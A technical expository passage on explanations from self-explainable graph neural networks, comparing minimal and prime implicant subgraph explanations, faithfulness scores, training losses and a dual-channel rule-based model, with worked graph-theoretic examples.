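The extractor q of a self-explainable GNN selects a subgraph by giving every edge e a score p(e) between 0 and 1. During training, the extractor and the classifier f adjust their weights to lower a loss, which is the sum of a prediction loss (high when the network gives the true label a low probability) and a penalty on the scores. Azzolin and colleagues analyse two kinds of penalty. The self-explainable GNN called GISST uses the average score:

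loss = prediction loss + λ · (sum of p(e) over all edges) / |E|,

where |E| is the number of edges and λ sets the weight of the penalty. GISST also has an entropy term, which is meant to push scores towards 0 or 1. (The first preprint prints this term with the wrong sign, so that it would favour scores of ½. This does not affect the result below, because the term is 0 when every score is 0 or 1.)

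Another network, GSAT, compares each score with a fixed baseline r, such as 0.5:

loss = prediction loss + λ · sum over all edges of [ p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)) ].

An edge with p = r adds nothing to the penalty, and an edge with p = 1 adds λ log(1/r), which is about 0.69λ for r = 0.5 and 0.36λ for r = 0.7.

To find out which explanations these losses favour, Azzolin and colleagues make three assumptions. The classifier f gives the true label for every graph, the whole network makes no errors, and the scores are all-or-nothing. For GISST this means that selected edges have score 1 and all others 0, and for GSAT that selected edges have score 1 and all others r. If R is the selected subgraph and |R| its number of edges, the losses become

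prediction loss + λ · |R| / |E| and prediction loss + λ · |R| · log(1/r).

The prediction loss is already at its minimum, and |E|, λ and r do not depend on R. The total loss is therefore lowest when R has the fewest edges of all the subgraphs to which f gives G's label. Since f is always right, these are the subgraphs whose true label matches G's. So the loss is lowest exactly when the extractor returns a minimal explanation for every graph, with size measured in edges.

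The property "some node has at least three neighbours" holds in the four-node drawing from the first section, a triangle abc with d attached to c. The GISST penalty is λ for selecting all four edges and 0.75λ for selecting only the star with edges ca, cb and cd. No two edges are enough for a positive label, so the star is the minimal explanation. This result depends on a sensible λ. If λ is 0, the loss does not penalise extra edges. If λ is too high, a real network can lower its loss by selecting too little and getting some labels wrong.

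The assumption about f is demanding because it requires the classifier to be right about every graph, including tiny fragments that may never occur in the training data. No message-passing network can meet this requirement for triangles, as the example of the six-cycle and the two triangles showed.

Symmetry can also prevent a network from reaching the minimum loss that the theorem describes, a problem the paper does not discuss. Extractors usually compute an edge's score from the vectors of its two end nodes. Suppose G is a single uncoloured triangle and the property is "there is an edge". One edge is a minimal explanation, but all three nodes have the same vector, so all three edges get the same score. The extractor must then select all of them or none, and it cannot reach the lowest loss on this graph unless something else breaks the tie.

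If f does not have to be the true classifier, the loss can be just as low for explanations that are unrelated to the property. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) give an example in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them*. Their graphs contain red and blue nodes, and the label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The extractor can compute the label from the whole graph, then return the violet node if the label is positive and the green node if it is negative. The classifier only has to map the colour to the label. The network makes no errors and each explanation is a single node, but neither the green node nor the violet node is relevant to the task.

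They prove that such a solution reaches the lowest possible loss for GSAT and four other self-explainable GNNs, provided that every graph contains one such node for each label. This does not contradict the earlier theorem. A graph made up of a single violet node has no blue or red nodes, so its true label is negative. A classifier that labels it positive makes an error that the theorem's first assumption rules out.

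The same can happen with motifs. If every molecule in a dataset contains carbon and hydrogen, an extractor could select a carbon atom for "toxic" and a hydrogen atom for "non-toxic", even if toxicity depends only on some motif. A small explanation and perfect accuracy therefore do not show that the explanation is minimal in the sense of the definition. To check this, we need to know whether the selected subgraph has the true property, not just how f labels it.

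### The match for existential formulas

Azzolin and colleagues prove the following theorem:

*If an existential formula defines the positive label and G is positive, every minimal explanation of G is also a prime implicant explanation.*

We first consider only induced subgraphs. Let R be a minimal explanation. R has the same label as G, so the formula is true of R. Every R′ between R and G is an extension of R, so the formula is true of R′ too. R therefore meets the first condition for a prime implicant explanation. It also meets the second, because a proper subgraph of R that kept the label under every restoration would be positive on its own, and R is the smallest positive subgraph.

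The last step requires that removing anything from R reduces its size. Counting nodes is enough for induced subgraphs, but for ordinary subgraphs we need to count both nodes and edges, because removing an edge can leave the number of nodes unchanged. For example, if the property is "contains a path on three nodes" and G is a triangle, the whole triangle has as few nodes as any positive subgraph, but it is not a prime implicant explanation because one of its edges is superfluous.

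The converse of the theorem is false, because a prime implicant explanation need not be minimal, as the earlier example with a triangle and a four-cycle shows. But when the property is the presence of one motif as an ordinary subgraph, the two kinds of explanation coincide, because both are exactly the copies of the motif.

The list theorem limits the size of explanations (the rest of this subsection is not from the paper). If the formula has k variables, a prime implicant explanation of a positive graph has at most k nodes, however large the graph is. The explanation contains a witness, and the subgraph induced by the witness already keeps the label under every restoration, so the explanation contains nothing else.

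Every extension of R is positive, including those with nodes that G lacks, so the explanation also holds outside G. A chemist can therefore apply it to a new molecule that contains R. The definition of a prime implicant explanation does not require this, because it covers only subgraphs of G.

An induced subgraph can contain edges that the explanation does not need. Suppose the property is "some node has at least three neighbours" and the only such nodes belong to a separate four-clique. The smallest positive induced subgraph is the whole clique, which has six edges. With ordinary subgraphs, the smallest explanation is a star made of three of those edges.

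Azzolin and colleagues call prime implicant explanations intractable to find and to check, since both tasks involve the labels of all possible subgraphs. For an arbitrary classifier, checking a five-node explanation R in a 25-node graph G means considering all 2²⁰ ways, about a million, to restore the 20 nodes outside R. But for existential properties, almost all of this work is unnecessary. If R is positive, so is every induced subgraph between R and G. If each single-node deletion from R gives a negative graph, so does deleting several nodes. Checking R therefore takes only six classifications, one for R and one for each single-node deletion.

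An explanation is also easy to find. Starting with G, we consider each node once and delete it if the graph stays positive without it. The remaining graph is a prime implicant explanation. To see why, consider a node v that we kept. If the final graph stayed positive without v, then the graph in which we tested v, which is at least as large, would also have stayed positive without v, so we would have deleted it. For a 25-node graph, this procedure takes at most 25 classifications. The result may not be the smallest explanation. In the graph with a triangle and a four-cycle, the procedure returns the four-cycle if it starts with a node of the triangle.

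The argument that a small subgraph can explain the presence of a motif requires that adding nodes never changes the network's answer from "yes" to "no". A monotone network with a sum readout always has this property. An ordinary GNN may lack it even when the task is to detect a motif, because the network may have learned something else.

### Why the theorem needs induced subgraphs

The proof in the first preprint uses the fact that every larger subgraph still contains the witness nodes. This is enough for induced subgraphs, but the paper's extractors return ordinary subgraphs, and restoring a missing edge can change the relations between those nodes.

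A minimal explanation is not always a prime implicant explanation, as a counterexample (not from the paper) shows. The property is "contains an induced five-cycle", and the graph consists of a house and a separate five-cycle. The graph is positive because of the separate cycle. Removing the chord lr from the house leaves another five-cycle. It has five nodes and five edges, and no positive subgraph can be smaller, so it is a minimal explanation, just like the separate cycle. But restoring only the chord gives a house, which contains no induced five-cycle. The label becomes negative, so the house without its chord is not a prime implicant explanation.

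This explanation is wrong because it shows a five-cycle that is not induced in G, in a part of G that has nothing to do with the label. The training loss is the same for this explanation and the separate cycle, because both have five edges and f classifies each as positive on its own. The same problem occurs in a smaller example, where the property is "contains an induced path on three nodes" and the graph consists of a triangle and a separate path on three nodes. The triangle without one of its edges is a minimal explanation, but it is not a prime implicant explanation.

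The theorem holds if either of two conditions is met:

- All subgraphs are induced. Then it holds for every existential formula.
- The formula contains no negated edge atoms. Then it also holds for ordinary subgraphs, because restoring edges cannot make the formula false.

Negated equalities are harmless in both cases, so the usual formulas for a star and an ordinary five-cycle are safe. If explanations may leave out colours, as Azzolin and colleagues allow, then colours need the same care as edges, and the formula must not negate colour atoms either. For example, suppose the property is "some node is not red" and the graph has one red node and one uncoloured node. The red node without its colour is a minimal explanation, since it is a single node that is not red. Restoring the colour makes the explanation's label negative.

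### Properties without gaps

The theorem's proof hardly uses the quantifiers. It only needs the following condition:

*If R is a subgraph of G and both are positive, every graph between R and G is positive.*

Whenever this condition holds, a minimal explanation of a positive graph is a prime implicant explanation. The argument is the same as before.

Azzolin and colleagues give the example "exactly one node is red", a property that is not existential but for which the two notions still agree. The minimal explanation is the red node with its colour. Every subgraph of G that contains this explanation has exactly one red node, so the label stays the same. The explanation depends on G more than it does for an existential property, because the red node is a sufficient reason only because we already know that the rest of G contains no other red node.

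The condition covers every property that survives extension, whether or not first-order logic can express it. "Contains a cycle" survives extension, so its minimal explanations are also prime implicant explanations, although they have no fixed size limit because a cycle can be arbitrarily long. The condition also covers every property that survives deletion. The properties without gaps are exactly those of the form "P and Q", where P survives extension and Q survives deletion (this claim and the next example are not from the paper). "Exactly one red node" combines "at least one red node", which survives extension, with "at most one red node", which survives deletion.

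Every such combination has no gaps. If R and G both have P and Q, a graph between them has P because it extends R, and it has Q because it is a subgraph of G. Conversely, every property without gaps is such a combination. Let P be "contains a positive graph" and Q be "is contained in a positive graph". A positive graph has both because every graph contains itself, and a graph with both lies between two positive graphs, so it is positive.

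The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Consider the property "there is a red node, or there are exactly two blue nodes". A graph of two blue nodes is positive, adding a third blue node makes it negative, and then adding a red node makes it positive again, so this property has a gap. But restoring more of the graph to a minimal explanation never makes the label negative. If the graph has a red node, the minimal explanation is a single red node, which keeps the label positive whatever else we restore. If it has no red node, the minimal explanation is its two blue nodes, and there is no third blue node to restore.

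### Faithfulness and repeated motifs

Researchers often judge explanations by their faithfulness, which measures how the label reacts to changes in the graph. Azzolin and colleagues use a score with two parts. Let c be the probability that the label changes when we randomly alter the complement, meaning the part of G outside R, and let d be the probability that it changes when we randomly damage R itself. Then

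Suf(R) = e^(−c) and Nec(R) = 1 − e^(−d),

and faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 · Suf · Nec / (Suf + Nec). Suf stands for sufficiency and Nec for necessity. A good explanation should keep the label when the rest of the graph changes and lose it when the explanation is damaged. If one of the two values is 0, so is the harmonic mean.

The first preprint describes necessity as 1 when every way of damaging R changes the label, but the printed formula gives 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, for d = 1. Sufficiency can never fall below 1/e, or about 0.37. The highest possible faithfulness is therefore about 0.77.

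The exponentials only change the scale of each part taken separately, but they can change how explanations rank once the parts are combined. Suppose explanation A fails to secure the label nine times out of ten, with c = 0.9 and d = 1, and explanation B has c = 0 and d = 0.3. The printed exponential formulas rank A higher, with 0.49 against 0.41 for B. Using 1 − c and d instead ranks B higher, with 0.46 against 0.18 for A.

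In a graph of three separate triangles, one triangle is a minimal explanation for the property "contains a triangle", and by the theorem it is also a prime implicant explanation. The graph still contains a triangle whatever we delete from the other two, so c = 0 and sufficiency is 1. But those two triangles remain if we delete any part of the explanation, so d = 0 and necessity is 0. Its faithfulness is therefore 0, the lowest possible score. Azzolin and colleagues prove that this can happen with a simpler example, in which a single edge is the explanation for "there is an edge" in a graph with several edges.

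The table compares four explanations for the three triangles. Here, an alteration deletes either all the edges of the explanation or all the edges of its complement, and leaves the nodes in place.

| Explanation | Edges | Sufficiency | Necessity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One triangle | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One edge from each triangle | 3 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| One triangle and one edge from each of the others | 5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
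| The whole graph | 9 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The five-edge explanation has the highest possible score, although two of its edges look arbitrary to a human reader. For the property "there is an edge", only the whole graph has the highest possible score, because any edge left out of the explanation would keep the label positive.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for every classifier, sufficiency is 1 exactly when R contains a prime implicant explanation, which explains these scores. The result assumes that explanations are sets of edges and that every combination of deletions has some chance of occurring. If sufficiency is 1, no deletion from the complement changes the label, so R meets the first condition for a prime implicant explanation. We can then remove edges from R until removing any more would break that condition, and the remaining edges form a prime implicant explanation. Conversely,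 if R contains a prime implicant explanation M, every graph between R and G is also between M and G, so it keeps the label and sufficiency is 1.

Necessity is above 0 exactly when R shares an edge with every prime implicant explanation of G. The first preprint states this only for prime implicant explanations inside R, which overlap R anyway, but its proof clearly concerns all those of G. The proof covers only one direction, but a short argument (not from the paper) gives both. G∖R is what remains of G without the edges of R. Damaging R is the same as altering the complement of G∖R, so R has necessity 0 exactly when G∖R has sufficiency 1. This means that G∖R contains a prime implicant explanation, which therefore shares no edge with R.

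For motifs, this means that a single copy has non-zero necessity only if it shares an edge with every other copy. For example, a diamond consists of two triangles that share an edge, so either triangle has non-zero necessity. If we delete each edge of the explanation with probability ½, the label changes exactly when the shared edge is deleted, so d = 0.5 and necessity is 0.39. If a graph has two or more copies that share no edges, each single copy has necessity 0.

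Sufficiency also depends on how the complement is altered. In their 2026 paper, Azzolin and colleagues sort existing sufficiency scores by whether they delete the whole complement, delete edges at random, or replace the complement with that of another graph. Deleting the whole complement is the weakest of these tests for the house without its chord. It leaves a five-cycle, so this misleading explanation gets a sufficiency of 1. If we instead delete each edge of the complement with probability ½, the label changes when the chord stays and the separate cycle loses at least one edge. This happens with probability 31/64 and lowers sufficiency to 0.62. Replacing the complement reveals explanations that hold only within G. A single red node is enough for "at least one red node" whatever the new complement contains, but it fails for "exactly one red node" if the new complement contains another.

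One of the three triangles can still be a good reason for the label when its faithfulness is 0. The score shows that the triangle explains why the graph is positive, but not what we would have to change to make it negative. For that, we have to remove at least one edge from every triangle. The smallest sets of edges that do this contain one edge from each triangle, and there are 27 of them, compared with three triangles that explain the positive label. If a classifier labels a molecule mutagenic because it contains an NO₂ group, and the molecule has two, either group justifies the label, but a chemist who wants to make the molecule harmless needs to know about both.

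## What subgraphs show when the classifier tests a global property

Azzolin and colleagues prove that a classifier testing "there is an edge" and one testing "every node has a neighbour" have the same minimal explanations for any graph they label the same way. Minimal explanations therefore do not distinguish between these two very different properties.

If both labels are positive, the graph has at least one edge. A single edge with its two ends satisfies both formulas, and nothing smaller satisfies either, so the minimal explanations for both classifiers are the single edges. If both labels are negative, the graph has no edges. Both classifiers also label any single node negative, so the minimal explanations are the single nodes.

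The proof concerns a modest requirement, that an explanation should give some information about the classifier beyond the label. At its weakest, this requires two different classifiers to have different explanations for at least one graph to which they give the same label. Minimal explanations do not meet even this requirement. Anyone can tell the two classifiers apart by trying a graph that has both an edge and a node without neighbours, because they label such graphs differently, but the explanations add no information beyond those labels.

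### Thousands of classifiers with the same explanations

The same argument applies beyond the two formulas to any property that a single edge has and no graph without edges has, though this generalisation is not from the paper. Every positive graph contains an edge, so its minimal explanations are again its single edges. A single node is negative, so the minimal explanations of a negative graph are its single nodes. Examples of such properties are "the graph is connected and has at least two nodes", "the number of edges is odd" and "there is an edge but no triangle".

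There are 18 uncoloured graphs with at most four nodes. The condition fixes the labels of five of them (the four graphs without edges and the single edge) and leaves the other 13 free, so 2¹³ = 8,192 classifiers differ from one another on these graphs. Once we know a graph's label, its minimal explanations are the same for every one of these classifiers that gives it that label.

Some methods try to describe a whole classifier by collecting its explanations for many individual graphs. Azzolin and colleagues point out that this does not help tell these classifiers apart. If two classifiers have the same explanations on every graph where their labels agree, their collections from those graphs are also the same. Adding the graphs where the labels differ does not change this, because for each of the 8,192 classifiers, the collection contains only the single edge for the positive label and only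 the single node for the negative label.

Training favours these explanations. On a star with ten nodes, the GISST penalty from the previous section is λ/9 for selecting one edge and λ for selecting all nine, so the loss is lower for the one-edge explanation, which fits thousands of classifiers. Azzolin and colleagues expect many methods that explain an already trained network, such as GNNExplainer, to favour such explanations too, because these methods also search for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction.

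### Edge covers

Prime implicant explanations do separate the two original classifiers, as a triangle abc shows. For "there is an edge", any one edge keeps the label positive whatever else we restore, so the prime implicant explanations are the three single edges. For "every node has a neighbour", the edge ab is not enough, because we could restore c without its edges, and c would then have no neighbour. Any two edges touch all three nodes and keep the label positive, so the prime implicant explanations are the three pairs of edges.

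In general, the prime implicant explanations for "every node has a neighbour" are the minimal edge covers. An edge cover is a set of edges that touches every node, and it is minimal if removing any edge leaves some node untouched. Azzolin and colleagues also prove that if we collect explanations over all finite graphs with a given label, every minimal explanation appears among the prime implicant explanations, because a minimal explanation, taken as a whole graph, is its own prime implicant explanation. So the collected prime implicant explanations are never less informative than the minimal ones, and for this pair of classifiers they are more informative.

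Whether the explanations separate the two classifiers depends on what counts as a subgraph (this point is not from the paper). Restoring c without its edges matters only if the resulting graph counts as lying between the explanation and the triangle. Extractors that score edges never return a node without neighbours. If we restrict the restorations to subgraphs without isolated nodes, every non-empty set of edges is positive for both classifiers. Each single edge is then a prime implicant explanation for both, so the explanations again fail to distinguish them.

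### The size of a sufficient explanation

Explanations that are prime implicants can be large. (The calculations in this subsection are not from the paper.) In a star with a centre and nine leaves, each leaf has only one edge, so an edge cover needs all nine edges, and the explanation is the whole graph.

A minimal cover of a six-cycle has three or four edges. An edge is superfluous if other edges in the cover touch both its ends, so each edge in a minimal cover has an end that no other edge in the cover touches. The cover is therefore a collection of separate stars, which in a six-cycle can have only one or two edges each. Three single edges cover the six nodes, and so do two paths with two edges each.

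If we may delete nodes but not individual edges, the cores of the property are the sets of nodes that keep the label positive whichever deleted nodes are restored. These are the sets in which every node of the graph has a neighbour, which graph theorists call total dominating sets. In the ten-node star, the centre and one leaf are enough, so the explanation shrinks from nine edges to two nodes.

In a six-cycle with nodes numbered 1 to 6 in order, every minimal set has exactly four nodes. The neighbours of the even nodes are 1 and 3, 3 and 5, and 5 and 1. The set must contain at least one node from each pair, so it needs at least two of the three odd nodes. By the same argument, it needs at least two even nodes. Any two odd and any two even nodes are enough, so a minimal set contains no others.

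Azzolin and colleagues conclude from examples like edge covers that prime implicant explanations can be prohibitively large. This is always true when we can delete edges, because each edge touches only two nodes, so covering n nodes takes at least n/2 edges. When we can delete only nodes, the explanation is a total dominating set, and its size depends on the graph. Two nodes are enough for a star of any size, but if no node has more than d neighbours, the set has at least n/d nodes. For a molecule with 40 atoms, none of which has more than four neighbours, the explanation has at least 10 atoms in the node version and 20 bonds in the edge version.

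Finding some explanation of this kind is easy, because the one-pass deletion procedure from the previous section also works for edges if we leave the nodes in place. Finding a smallest one is harder in some versions. Fast algorithms exist for finding a smallest edge cover, but finding a smallest total dominating set is NP-hard. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports a similar gap for propositional formulas in general. A program can find a prime implicant with a linear number of calls to an NP solver, but finding a shortest one is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class believed to be harder than NP.

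### Universal properties

A universal property still holds when nodes are deleted, so every induced subgraph of a positive graph is positive. Any single node is therefore a minimal explanation. It is also a prime implicant explanation, because restoring other nodes never makes the label negative.

Subgraph explanations of universal properties are worthless because they don't distinguish one property from another. In a path with ten nodes, each single node explains why the path has no triangle, no five-clique and no node with more than two neighbours. The empty set is a core for every universal property, so the explanation contains a node only because a graph must have at least one.

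The previous section showed that minimal explanations are prime implicant explanations for all properties without gaps, including the universal ones. This agreement does not indicate a good explanation, because an uninformative subgraph can satisfy both definitions, as in the example.

Prime implicant explanations can even fail the weak requirement that minimal explanations failed. The classifiers "some node is red" and "every node is red" are an example. (It is not from the paper, and it assumes that we can delete only whole nodes, not their colours.) Both classifiers are positive only if every node is red, and then each single node is a prime implicant explanation for both. Both are negative only if no node is red, and each single node is then also a prime implicant explanation for both. So the two classifiers have the same explanations on every graph they label the same way. Collecting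 the explanations over all graphs does not distinguish them either, since the explanation is always a single red node for a positive label and a single node that is not red for a negative label.

If we may also delete colours, a single red node is still enough for "some node is red", but "every node is red" now needs all the nodes with their colours, because we could restore any missing node without its colour.

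Edges can have the same effect. The property "every two nodes are joined" is universal, so if we delete only nodes from a complete graph with ten nodes, a single node is a prime implicant explanation. If we can also delete edges, a subgraph that leaves out even one edge is not sufficient, because we can restore all ten nodes without that edge and the result is not complete. Only the whole graph, with its 45 edges, is then sufficient, though the minimal explanation is still a single node.

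"Triangle-free" does not change in this way, because deleting edges never creates a triangle. Its formula negates every edge atom, so it stays true when edges are deleted, whereas the formula for "every two nodes are joined" requires edges to be present. Universal properties like "triangle-free" have worthless explanations whatever we delete. Those that require edges have either worthless or very large explanations, depending on a technical choice in the definition that users of the explainer may never hear about.

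### A hub and its leaves

The property "some node is joined to all others" is neither existential nor universal. In a star with a hub and three leaves, any single node is a minimal explanation, because a graph with only one node satisfies the property trivially. This includes the leaves, which are clearly poor reasons for the label.

If we delete only nodes, the hub is the only prime implicant explanation. It stays joined to everything we restore. A single leaf fails as soon as we restore a second leaf without the hub, and two or three leaves without the hub are negative from the start. The same is true of every graph with this property: the prime implicant explanations are exactly the nodes that are joined to all others. (To see why, suppose that a set contains none of these nodes. We can restore everything except them. If some node were then joined to all the rest, it would also be joined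 to the nodes we left out, so it would be one of them.)

This explanation is good only for someone who can see the whole graph, because it shows the node's position in that graph. The hub on its own is a node without edges, identical to a leaf on its own. A method that cuts out explanations and sorts them by shape would therefore put the hub and the leaves in the same group.

If we can also delete edges, the explanation must include all the hub's edges, since we could otherwise restore a leaf without its edge to the hub. The explanation is then the whole star, which shows the reason even when separated from the rest of the graph, but has n − 1 edges in a graph with n nodes.

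Azzolin and colleagues give a similar example for a negative label. A graph has three nodes, u₁, u₂ and u₃, and a single edge between u₁ and u₂. The classifier tests whether every node has a neighbour. It answers "no", and a user would expect the explanation to be u₃. But any single node on its own has no neighbour, so all three nodes are minimal explanations. The prime implicant definition gives the expected answer, because restoring the edge and its other endpoint gives u₁ or u₂ a neighbour, whereas nothing in the graph can give u₃ one. An extractor that scores edges cannot return u₃, because u₃ has no edge.

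### Majorities, and testing by restoration

Suppose the property is "more blue nodes than red" and a graph has 60 blue and 40 red nodes. A single blue node is a minimal explanation. To keep the label positive under every restoration, an explanation needs more than 40 blue nodes, so the prime implicant explanations are the sets of 41 blue nodes (this example and the probabilities below are not from the papers). Any 41 of the 60 will do, and a picture of them shows that blue nodes outnumber red less clearly than the two counts do.

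Azzolin and colleagues (2026) propose a score, the Extension Sufficiency Test, that would reveal the single blue node. It measures the largest change in the network's prediction across the graphs between the explanation and the whole graph. If none of these graphs changes the prediction, the explanation meets the first condition for a prime implicant explanation.

Narrower tests miss some bad explanations. The network from the previous section whose explanations hide how it classifies graphs returns a green node as its explanation whenever blue nodes do not outnumber red ones. If we delete everything except the green node, no blue or red nodes remain, so the answer is still "no" and the explanation seems sufficient. Deleting edges never changes the answer, because it depends only on the node colours. But restoring a few blue nodes without any red ones changes the answer to "yes".

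There are far too many graphs between an explanation and the whole graph to try them all, so the test uses a sample, with 50 per graph in the paper's experiments. This is a real limitation for global properties. If the explanation is the single blue node from the example and we restore each of the other 99 nodes with probability ½, the label becomes negative only about 2% of the time, because most samples still have a blue majority. The chance that at least one of 50 samples has a negative label is about two in three. An explanation with 40 blue nodes, one too few, fails only if we restore all the red nodes and none of the remaining blue ones, which has probability 2⁻⁶⁰.

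The measured rejection rates are consistent with this. On networks deliberately trained to return green and violet nodes, the test rejected 48 to 49% of the explanations. The paper reports that this rate rises to about 65% with more samples, while the other scores it compares either do not improve or level off at about 17%.

The test can also reject a good explanation if a restored graph is so unlike the training data that the network gives it an arbitrary label. The test checks only whether an explanation contains enough, so it cannot detect one that contains too much. For example, it never rejects the whole graph, because there is nothing left to restore.

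### Citing what is missing

If a classifier tests for a motif with at least two nodes and the graph does not contain it, a single node is both a minimal and a prime implicant explanation, because every subgraph of that graph also lacks the motif. The classifier's output is due to the motif's absence, but a subgraph can only show what is present.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study the same problem for image classifiers in *What is Missing?*. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. One can build such a neuron with a negative connection from a neuron that detects the concept and a positive input from somewhere else. The hand-built network for "every node has a neighbour" has this design, with the constant 1 as the positive input and a negative connection from each neighbour.

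Attribution methods score the parts of an input by their influence on the output, so they highlight only what the input contains. Hesse and colleagues note that a classifier may recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout, but a picture of a setter has no such snout to highlight.

It is easier to specify what is missing from a graph than from a picture, because each pair of nodes in a fixed set is either joined or not. Ten nodes, for example, form 45 pairs. An explanation could cite pairs that are not joined as well as pairs that are. It is sufficient if every graph on the same nodes that matches the original on the cited pairs has the same label.

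Three joined pairs are enough to certify that a graph contains a triangle, but we need at least 20 pairs to certify that a ten-node graph is triangle-free. Joined pairs don't help rule out a triangle, so suppose we cite only missing ones. There must be no triangle even if every uncited pair is an edge, so the uncited pairs must form a triangle-free graph. By Mantel's theorem, a triangle-free graph with n nodes has at most n²/4 edges, which is 25 for ten nodes. Ten nodes have 45 pairs, so we must cite at least 45 − 25 = 20 of them. The application to explanations is not from the papers.

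Mantel's theorem has a short proof. Take a node with the most neighbours, d. No two of these neighbours are adjacent, since that would make a triangle, so every edge has an end among the other n − d nodes. Each of those n − d nodes has at most d edges, so the graph has at most d(n − d) edges. This product is at most n²/4, its value when d is half of n.

If the ten nodes fall into two groups of five with no edges inside either group, citing the 20 pairs within the groups is enough to rule out a triangle, because two of any three nodes belong to the same group. The ten-node star needs more. Any two leaves are both joined to the centre, so an edge between them would complete a triangle, and the explanation must cite all 36 pairs of leaves. No triangle-free graph on ten nodes needs more than 36 pairs. We can add edges to any such graph until any further edge would complete a triangle. The result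 is connected, so it has at least nine of the 45 possible edges, and citing the remaining pairs, at most 36, is enough.

The table gives the smallest sufficient number of pairs for several labels of a ten-node graph. A range means the number depends on the graph.

| Label | Pairs to cite |
|---|---|
| Contains a triangle | 3 |
| Contains an induced five-cycle | 10 |
| Every node has a neighbour | 5 to 9 |
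| Some node has no neighbour | 9 |
| Some node is joined to all others | 9 |
| Connected | 9 |
| Not connected | 9 to 25 |
| Triangle-free | 20 to 36 |
| Every two nodes are joined | 45 |

The first two numbers stay the same for larger graphs, while all the others grow. At 100 nodes, showing that a triangle exists still takes three pairs, but showing that none exists takes at least 2,450. To show that none exists, we also need to know that the graph has no other nodes, because nodes the explanation doesn't mention could form a triangle.

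If explanations also cite missing pairs, an explanation of a motif such as the induced five-cycle would list the cycle's five edges and five missing chords. A house with its chord deleted could then no longer be mistaken for an induced five-cycle, because the explanation would have to cite the chord as missing, but the original graph contains it.

### Default classes

A classifier with two labels can look for evidence of one class and assign the other label whenever it finds none. The hand-built network for "some node has at least three neighbours" does this, since it outputs "no" only because no node has produced a number above 0.

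Trained networks also seem to learn the features of one class and predict the other by default. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) report this tendency in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, where they applied twelve explainers to eight GNN architectures on six datasets. They warn that explaining the default class is useless and can mislead.

The training loss of self-explainable networks favors empty explanations for the negative class (this argument is not from the papers). Suppose the label depends on whether a motif is present, and the extractor scores edges. For a graph with the motif, the extractor must select at least the motif's edges. For a graph without it, the penalty is lowest if the extractor selects no edges, and the classifier can still get the label right by treating an empty selection as "no". A network that reaches the minimum therefore selects no edges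 for the negative class. In practice, many extractors must select something. If an extractor always selects a fixed share of the edges, a graph without the motif still gets an explanation, but readers can't tell which edges mattered and which only filled the quota.

Default classes also make it harder to evaluate explainers. The usual benchmark on BA-2Motifs counts the attached house or five-cycle as the correct explanation. Suppose a classifier detects only houses and labels every other graph "five-cycle". It classifies the whole dataset correctly if the base graphs contain no houses, but the five-cycle plays no part in its decisions beyond not being a house. An explainer that correctly reports that the classifier found no house would score badly on half of the dataset, while one that highlights the five-cycle would score well despite misdescribing the classifier. Removing the five-cycle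 from a graph and checking whether the label stays the same would show which explanation is true.

### Counterexamples as explanations

A defender of subgraph explanations can reply that they should be used to explain why a universal property fails, not why it holds. Nobody explains why a graph has no triangle by pointing to a part of it, but if the graph does have one, that triangle fully explains why "triangle-free" is false. The negation of a universal formula is existential, so everything the previous section established about motifs applies to the negative label.

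The reply is right, and we can strengthen it with an argument that is not from the papers. Suppose we delete only nodes and collect the minimal explanations of all negative graphs. A universal property has a finite list of forbidden induced subgraphs, and we can drop any graph that contains a smaller one on the list. Each remaining graph is negative but becomes positive if we delete any of its nodes, so it is its own minimal explanation and appears in the collection. No other graph appears, because a minimal explanation is negative and contains no smaller negative graph. The collection is therefore the same as the list, which defines the property, so two different universal properties always have different collections, even though the explanations of their positive labels may be the same single nodes.

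Hesse and colleagues take a similar approach. To explain which absences count in favour of a class, they compute attributions for that class on images of other classes, where a concept whose absence supports the class is visible and gets a negative score. They also search for inputs that minimise a neuron's activation instead of maximising it. They tested both methods on a small hand-built network whose output responds to left-to-right motion and is suppressed by right-to-left motion. Unlike the standard methods, the modified ones revealed the suppression. However, the scores can be noisy, and a negative score does not prove that the network encodes an absence.

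A classifier for "triangle-free" can be explained with graphs that contain triangles. This explains the classifier well, but not why an individual graph belongs to the class. A chemist who asks why a particular molecule counts as non-toxic learns which motifs would have made it toxic, but no part of the molecule shows that it lacks all of them. If the list of forbidden motifs is known, a program can check the molecule for each one, and the completed check is a better justification than any subgraph. If the list has to come from explanations of a trained network, it may be incomplete, because the network may react to motifs that no graph in the dataset contains.

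The reply also extends to some properties that are not universal. In the graph with u₁, u₂ and u₃, the node without neighbours is a one-node explanation of why "every node has a neighbour" is false. If a graph is not connected, one node from each of two components is a prime implicant explanation when we delete only nodes, since restoring deleted nodes cannot connect the components. Both cases need the prime implicant definition, because a minimal explanation can be a node that has neighbours in the full graph in the first case, and any two non-adjacent nodes in the second. Both also assume that we know the rest of the graph, as "exactly one red node" does, because a new node could be a neighbour of the isolated node or connect the two components.

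For other properties, neither label has a small explanation. An explanation of why blue nodes outnumber 40 red ones must include 41 blue nodes, and an explanation of why they do not outnumber the red ones must include as many red nodes as the graph has blue ones. For "the number of nodes is even", deleting any one node changes the label, so the only prime implicant explanation of either label contains every node.

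## Experiments on motif and non-motif tasks, and explanations by rules

When the task is to decide whether a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue, neither label has a small subgraph explanation, but a single inequality expresses the property completely. Azzolin and colleagues therefore added to the self-explainable GNN a part that can output such inequalities, so the subgraph only has to explain what depends on the edges. They tested this "dual-channel GNN" on three synthetic and five real datasets.

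### A subgraph channel and a rule channel

The first channel is an ordinary self-explainable GNN. The second ignores the edges. It adds up the feature vectors of all nodes, multiplies the sum by trained weights and applies the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the features are colours, the sum contains the number of nodes of each colour, and the channel answers "yes" when

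w₁ · (number of red nodes) + w₂ · (number of blue nodes) + b ≥ 0.

Training penalises large weights, so the weights of irrelevant colours shrink towards 0 and a reader can leave them out.

The signs of the weights determine the logic of the rule (this argument is not from the paper). Assume that every node has exactly one colour.

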